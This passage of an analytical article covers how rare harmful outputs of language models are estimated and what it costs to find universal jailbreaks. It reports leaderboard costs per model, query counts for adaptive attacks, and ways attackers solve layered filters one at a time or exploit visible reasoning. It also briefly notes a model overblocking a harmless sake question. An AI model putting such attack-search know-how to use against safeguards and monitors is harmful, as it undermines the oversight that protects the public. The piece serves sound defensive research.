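The forecasts also depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, and estimating these by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a success. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

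They found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. An AI model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the most effective rewording. A tiny p measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many people make the same request in their own words.

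Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst-case risk of a held-out set of rewordings. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have appeared in both parts, and the predicted part was only a little over twice as large as the measured part.

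Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies it to extremely long answers. One could, for example, find the length that answers to one prompt in ten exceed, generate variations of those prompts, find the length that answers to one in ten of the variations exceed, and so on. Six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, and the method doesn't need access to a model's weights, so the team could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results are useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn that they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, because the prompts came from an artificial distribution over tokens.

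The best estimation method can depend on whether underestimates or overestimates matter more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small models. One method was usually more accurate when both errors counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer who wants to avoid even one catastrophic failure has reason to prefer overestimates.

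### Training a model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the most dangerous prompts far less likely to work. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

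The training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. It also needs a safeguard, because it can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of a password leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

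## Universal jailbreaks, which one person finds and everyone can use

People copy queries that have worked for someone else, whereas Anthropic's forecasts treat each new query as a separate draw from a distribution. All users of a hosted model face the same weights and filters, so an attack that works for one person will usually work for others until the developer patches it. The attacks most worth copying are universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, calls such an attack "a reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

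Suppose there are a million attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Without sharing, the expected number of successes is 1. If the first person to succeed immediately posts the prompt, and everyone after that uses it successfully, the expected number rises to about 368,000. The chance of at least one success is 63% either way, because sharing only affects attempts after the first success. Multiplying the number of attempts by the one-in-a-million chance underestimates the total when prompts are shared, because that chance applies only until someone succeeds.

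### Salted passwords

Cryptographers can stop one successful attack from helping with the next, with little extra computation. Software often turns a user's password into an encryption key by running it many times through a hash function, which is hard to reverse. An attacker who has stolen the encrypted data can try every password in a dictionary. Bellare, Tessaro and Ristenpart (2011), in *Multi-Instance Security and its Application to Password-Based Cryptography*, compare the computation needed to attack one user with that needed to attack many. With N passwords in the dictionary and c hash computations per guess, finding one user's password takes up to cN computations. Finding the passwords of m users also takes only about cN, because the attacker can test each resulting key against every user's data.

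A salt is a random string that the software mixes into each password before hashing and stores with the encrypted data. If every user has a different salt, the work of finding one password doesn't help find the others, and finding all m takes about mcN computations. With a billion passwords in the dictionary, 1,000 computations per guess and a machine that does ten billion a second, finding one password takes 100 seconds. Salts increase the time to find a million passwords from 100 seconds to about three years.

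The salt doesn't protect any single password, which can still be cracked in 100 seconds. Bellare and colleagues aim instead to prevent large-scale breaches, so they define security by a game that the attacker wins only by breaking all m instances. In the multi-user game for encryption, breaking one key was enough. They hide a random bit behind each key and ask the attacker whether the number of ones is odd or even. An attacker who knows all but one of the bits can still only guess. For salted passwords, they prove that an attacker who makes q hash computations has an advantage of at most about (q/mcN)ᵐ, leaving out the risk from the encryption scheme itself. With 100 passwords and half the necessary computations, this bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

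Nobody has a comparable salt for language models. Training a separate model for each user would be far too expensive, and it might not help, because many attacks transfer between models. Gray Swan built its prompt injection benchmarks from attacks that transferred. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. SmoothLLM's random noise differs for every attempt, somewhat like a salt, but a prompt that works despite the noise for one user will usually work for the rest.

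### The cost of finding the first one

When people can copy a jailbreak, the cost of finding it is more informative than the chance of success per query. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt costs c, finding a jailbreak costs c/p on average.

If each attempt costs one cent and p is one in a million, finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 on average. A criminal group could easily afford that. If 1,000 people share the jailbreak, the search costs $10 per person, and each later use costs only a few cents. Raising the average search cost to $100 million would require lowering p to 10⁻¹⁰.

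In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated this cost for the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. A program randomly combined known jailbreak methods into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester at FAR.AI put together another 500. The researchers tried these attacks on harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks). They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

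Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of those, it was tested on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on the full set. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would have only about a 3% chance of failing the first test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
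|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 | 0 |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is c/p again, but each attempt is now a whole candidate attack instead of a single prompt. For Gemini, the figures imply that each candidate cost about $5 to test. Since 1.8% of them were universal, finding one cost $5/0.018, or about $278.

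An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who screens each candidate with eight prompts, tests the promising ones with 103, and stops at the first confirmed success. They multiplied the cost per prompt by the average number of prompts per candidate and the average number of candidates needed, then corrected for near-duplicates, because many of the jailbreaks found may be variations on a single idea. In the four domains where the random search had succeeded, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the screening would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

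An attack on Grok that worked in at least one domain cost $58 on average. FAR.AI's announcement overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

### What the $14,200 means

For the two models without a universal jailbreak, the estimate comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about three in 1,000. At that rate or lower, an attacker would have to test at least 333 attacks on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost $14,200. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly three in 1,000 attacks worked, the chance of finding one among the first 100 would be 26%.

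The same $14,200 figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology. It depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

Errors by the automated judges may also partly explain the results in biology. In a sample that people checked, the judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If they missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology they missed a third, and at that rate even an attack that always worked would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, though, because expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did produce ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, offers another explanation for the strong results in The Cognitive Revolution's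 *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which is that developers began their work on safeguards with biology.

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which can be especially effective against the most robust models, because running them for so many combinations would have cost too much. Attackers who adapt to a model's responses might therefore spend less than the $14,200. According to the same interview's summary, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

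The value of p depends heavily on who is searching. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, so the average number of candidates needed to find a universal attack falls from 16 to 1.3. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If several models can give the same dangerous help, making the strongest one safer does little to stop an attacker who can break another for $58. It is unclear how often this applies, because the researchers checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would really help an attacker.

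### Learning from each response

A random search ignores the model's responses. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) examines how much an attacker can gain by using them. It measures how many bits of information each response reveals about the attacker's target. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In a guessing game, for example, one player picks a number between one and a million and the other has to guess it. If the only answers are "right" and "wrong", this takes about half a million guesses on average. If the answers also include "higher" and "lower", 20 guesses are enough, because each one can halve the remaining range.

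The same reasoning applies if exactly one of K equally likely prompts works. A blind guess succeeds with probability p = 1/K, so a blind search takes on the order of 1/p attempts. Identifying the right prompt takes log₂ K bits, which is the same as log₂(1/p). If no response can reveal more than I bits, whatever happened before, an attacker who wants to be nearly certain of the answer needs at least roughly

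log₂(1/p) / I attempts.

If p is one in a million, an attacker needs at least about 20 attempts when each response reveals one bit of information, 200 at a tenth of a bit and 2,000 at a hundredth. A real attacker may need more, because they may not know how to extract the information or which prompt to try next.

Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula replaces p with ε, the chance of error that the attacker will tolerate. That version can't be right as a general lower limit. If the target is a single yes-or-no fact and one response reveals it completely, one query is enough for any ε, but the formula gives a minimum of ten when ε is 0.1%. Their version for K candidates avoids this problem. Its minimum is ((1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1)/I queries, or about 17 for a million candidates, one bit per response and a 10% chance of error.

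They also ran adaptive attacks on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. The attacks tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden instructions or recover text that it had been trained to forget. The number of queries depended on what the attacker could see:

| Visible to the attacker | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The answer only | About 1,000 |
| The answer and the model's scores for possible tokens | About 100 |
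| The answer and the model's full reasoning | A few dozen |

When the estimated leak per response doubled, adaptive attacks needed about half as many queries. Attacks that ignored the responses needed far more and didn't follow this pattern. The agreement with theory is less exact than it looks, because Kaneko and Baldwin had to estimate the leak with another trained model. The models they tested are also old by late 2026, so the query counts are a poor guide to current models. Comparing the rows is more useful because it shows that a developer can make attacks harder by revealing less.

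*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (MBZUAI, 2025) suggests treating a rate limit as a budget of bits of information. If each attempt reveals at most a tenth of a bit, an attacker whose account allows 100 attempts can learn at most ten bits. Finding one prompt in a million takes about 20 bits, which two attackers with such accounts can learn by pooling their results.

### Limiting the number of attempts

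Banks can accept a secret as weak as a four-digit PIN because they limit the number of guesses. A thief who has three tries at a random PIN has a 0.03% chance of guessing it. Someone who steals 10,000 cards can expect to guess about three of the PINs, and has a 95% chance of guessing at least one. The bank can tolerate this because each correct guess gives access to only one account.

NIST's digital identity guidelines apply the same idea to logins and allow at most 100 failed attempts in a row on one account. An attacker guessing a random six-digit code would then have a one in 10,000 chance per account, and could expect to get into about 100 accounts out of a million.

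A limit per account protects a language model less well. Wrong guesses on one bank card reveal nothing about the PIN of another, but jailbreak attempts from different accounts all contribute to the same search, and one success can be used from any account. The limit mainly makes the search more expensive. If a new account costs a dollars and the developer bans it after L attempts, the average cost rises from c/p to

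(c + a/L) / p.

If c is one cent and p is one in a million, having to buy a new $5 account every 100 attempts raises the cost of the search from $10,000 to $60,000. If accounts cost $20 and last for five attempts, the search costs about $4 million.

Gleave thinks account bans are weak at present because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He says Anthropic blocks users in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise *a* without making users prove their identity.

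An organised group can make very many queries. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Jailbreaking was not the alleged purpose, but 29 million jailbreak attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would succeed 29 times on average.

### Monitoring and patching

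A long search produces many failures, which give the developer a chance to notice it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that with probability d it instead leads the developer to detect and stop the search. An attacker with no limit on attempts then succeeds before being caught with probability p/(p + d). If p is one in a million and d is one in 10,000, this is about 1%. If 100 separate groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63%.

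For this to work, the developer has to recognise attempts from different accounts as parts of one search, which requires stored data. Anthropic explains in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. It aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attacks quickly. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thought it likely that someone eventually would.

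Monitoring also misses any searching an attacker does first on another model, such as one with published weights, so the developer of the hosted model sees only the last few attempts.

Once a jailbreak is circulating, the number of successful uses depends on how quickly the developer blocks it. For example, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the model had stayed online and people had used the technique 1,000 times a day, there would have been 18,000 uses in the 18 days before the fix.

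Anthropic argues that this jailbreak was minor because it worked for a narrow set of tasks and every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The new filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The 99% is an average for the reported technique and may not hold for variations of it, though Anthropic says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

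Anthropic has proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort each use takes and how easily other people can obtain it. The last two criteria matter most for how widely a jailbreak spreads, because one that needs many skilled retries spreads less easily than one that works the first time and is already online.

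A developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or block a jailbreak it doesn't know about. The interview with Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about before the developer does. Sharing such a jailbreak widely makes the developer more likely to find out, while an attacker who uses it rarely may be able to keep using it for a long time.

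### When layers of defence multiply

Developers also combine several safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring the model's reasoning. If an attack has a 1% chance of getting past each of three safeguards, and they fail independently, it has a one in a million chance (0.01³) of getting past all three. If they don't fail independently, that chance can be as high as 1%, because any attack that gets past one safeguard may also get past the others.

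A filter usually gives the same result for the same prompt, so a 1% miss rate mostly means that it misses one attack in 100. Suppose two filters each miss 100 out of 10,000 attacks. About one attack gets past both if their misses are unrelated, but all 100 do if they miss the same attacks. Even when only one attack in 10,000 gets past both filters, that rate applies only to people still searching for it. Once someone finds it, it usually works for anyone who copies it.

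Responses can also weaken the layers by showing which one stopped an attack. An attacker who can solve three layers one at a time, keeping the progress made on each, needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total, instead of a million. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the same refusal whichever layer stopped the request.

Layers are more likely to share weaknesses if developers build them from the same model or train them on the same examples. Researchers disagree somewhat about probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of harm. Timm and colleagues recommend them because they can be harder to fool than filters that check only text. Gleave agrees that probes are efficient, but warns that several defences that use the same internal activity may fail together. If he could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that checks the whole conversation, including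 the model's reasoning. In his experience, a jailbroken model's reasoning usually still shows what the model is about to do.

Testing the layers separately doesn't show how often they all miss the same attack. Suppose a developer tests each of three filters on its own set of 300 attacks and none gets through. By the rule of three, each filter's miss rate is below about 1%. Multiplying the three limits gives one in a million, but that assumes the filters fail independently, which the developer still has to show. Showing directly that the combined rate is that low would again take about three million attempts on the complete system, with none getting through.

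Gleave spent a decade doubting that anyone could defend models reliably, but he now thinks defenders can have the advantage against people who want detailed help over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, so the defender also gets many chances to catch the attack. Gleave is less optimistic about cybersecurity, where the same code can serve attack or defence. A developer can block nearly all questions that resemble dangerous biology and accept that this will annoy some users, as when Fable 5 passed Gleave's question about fermenting sake to a weaker model. But blocking everything that resembles hacking would stop much of the ordinary programming that customers pay for.
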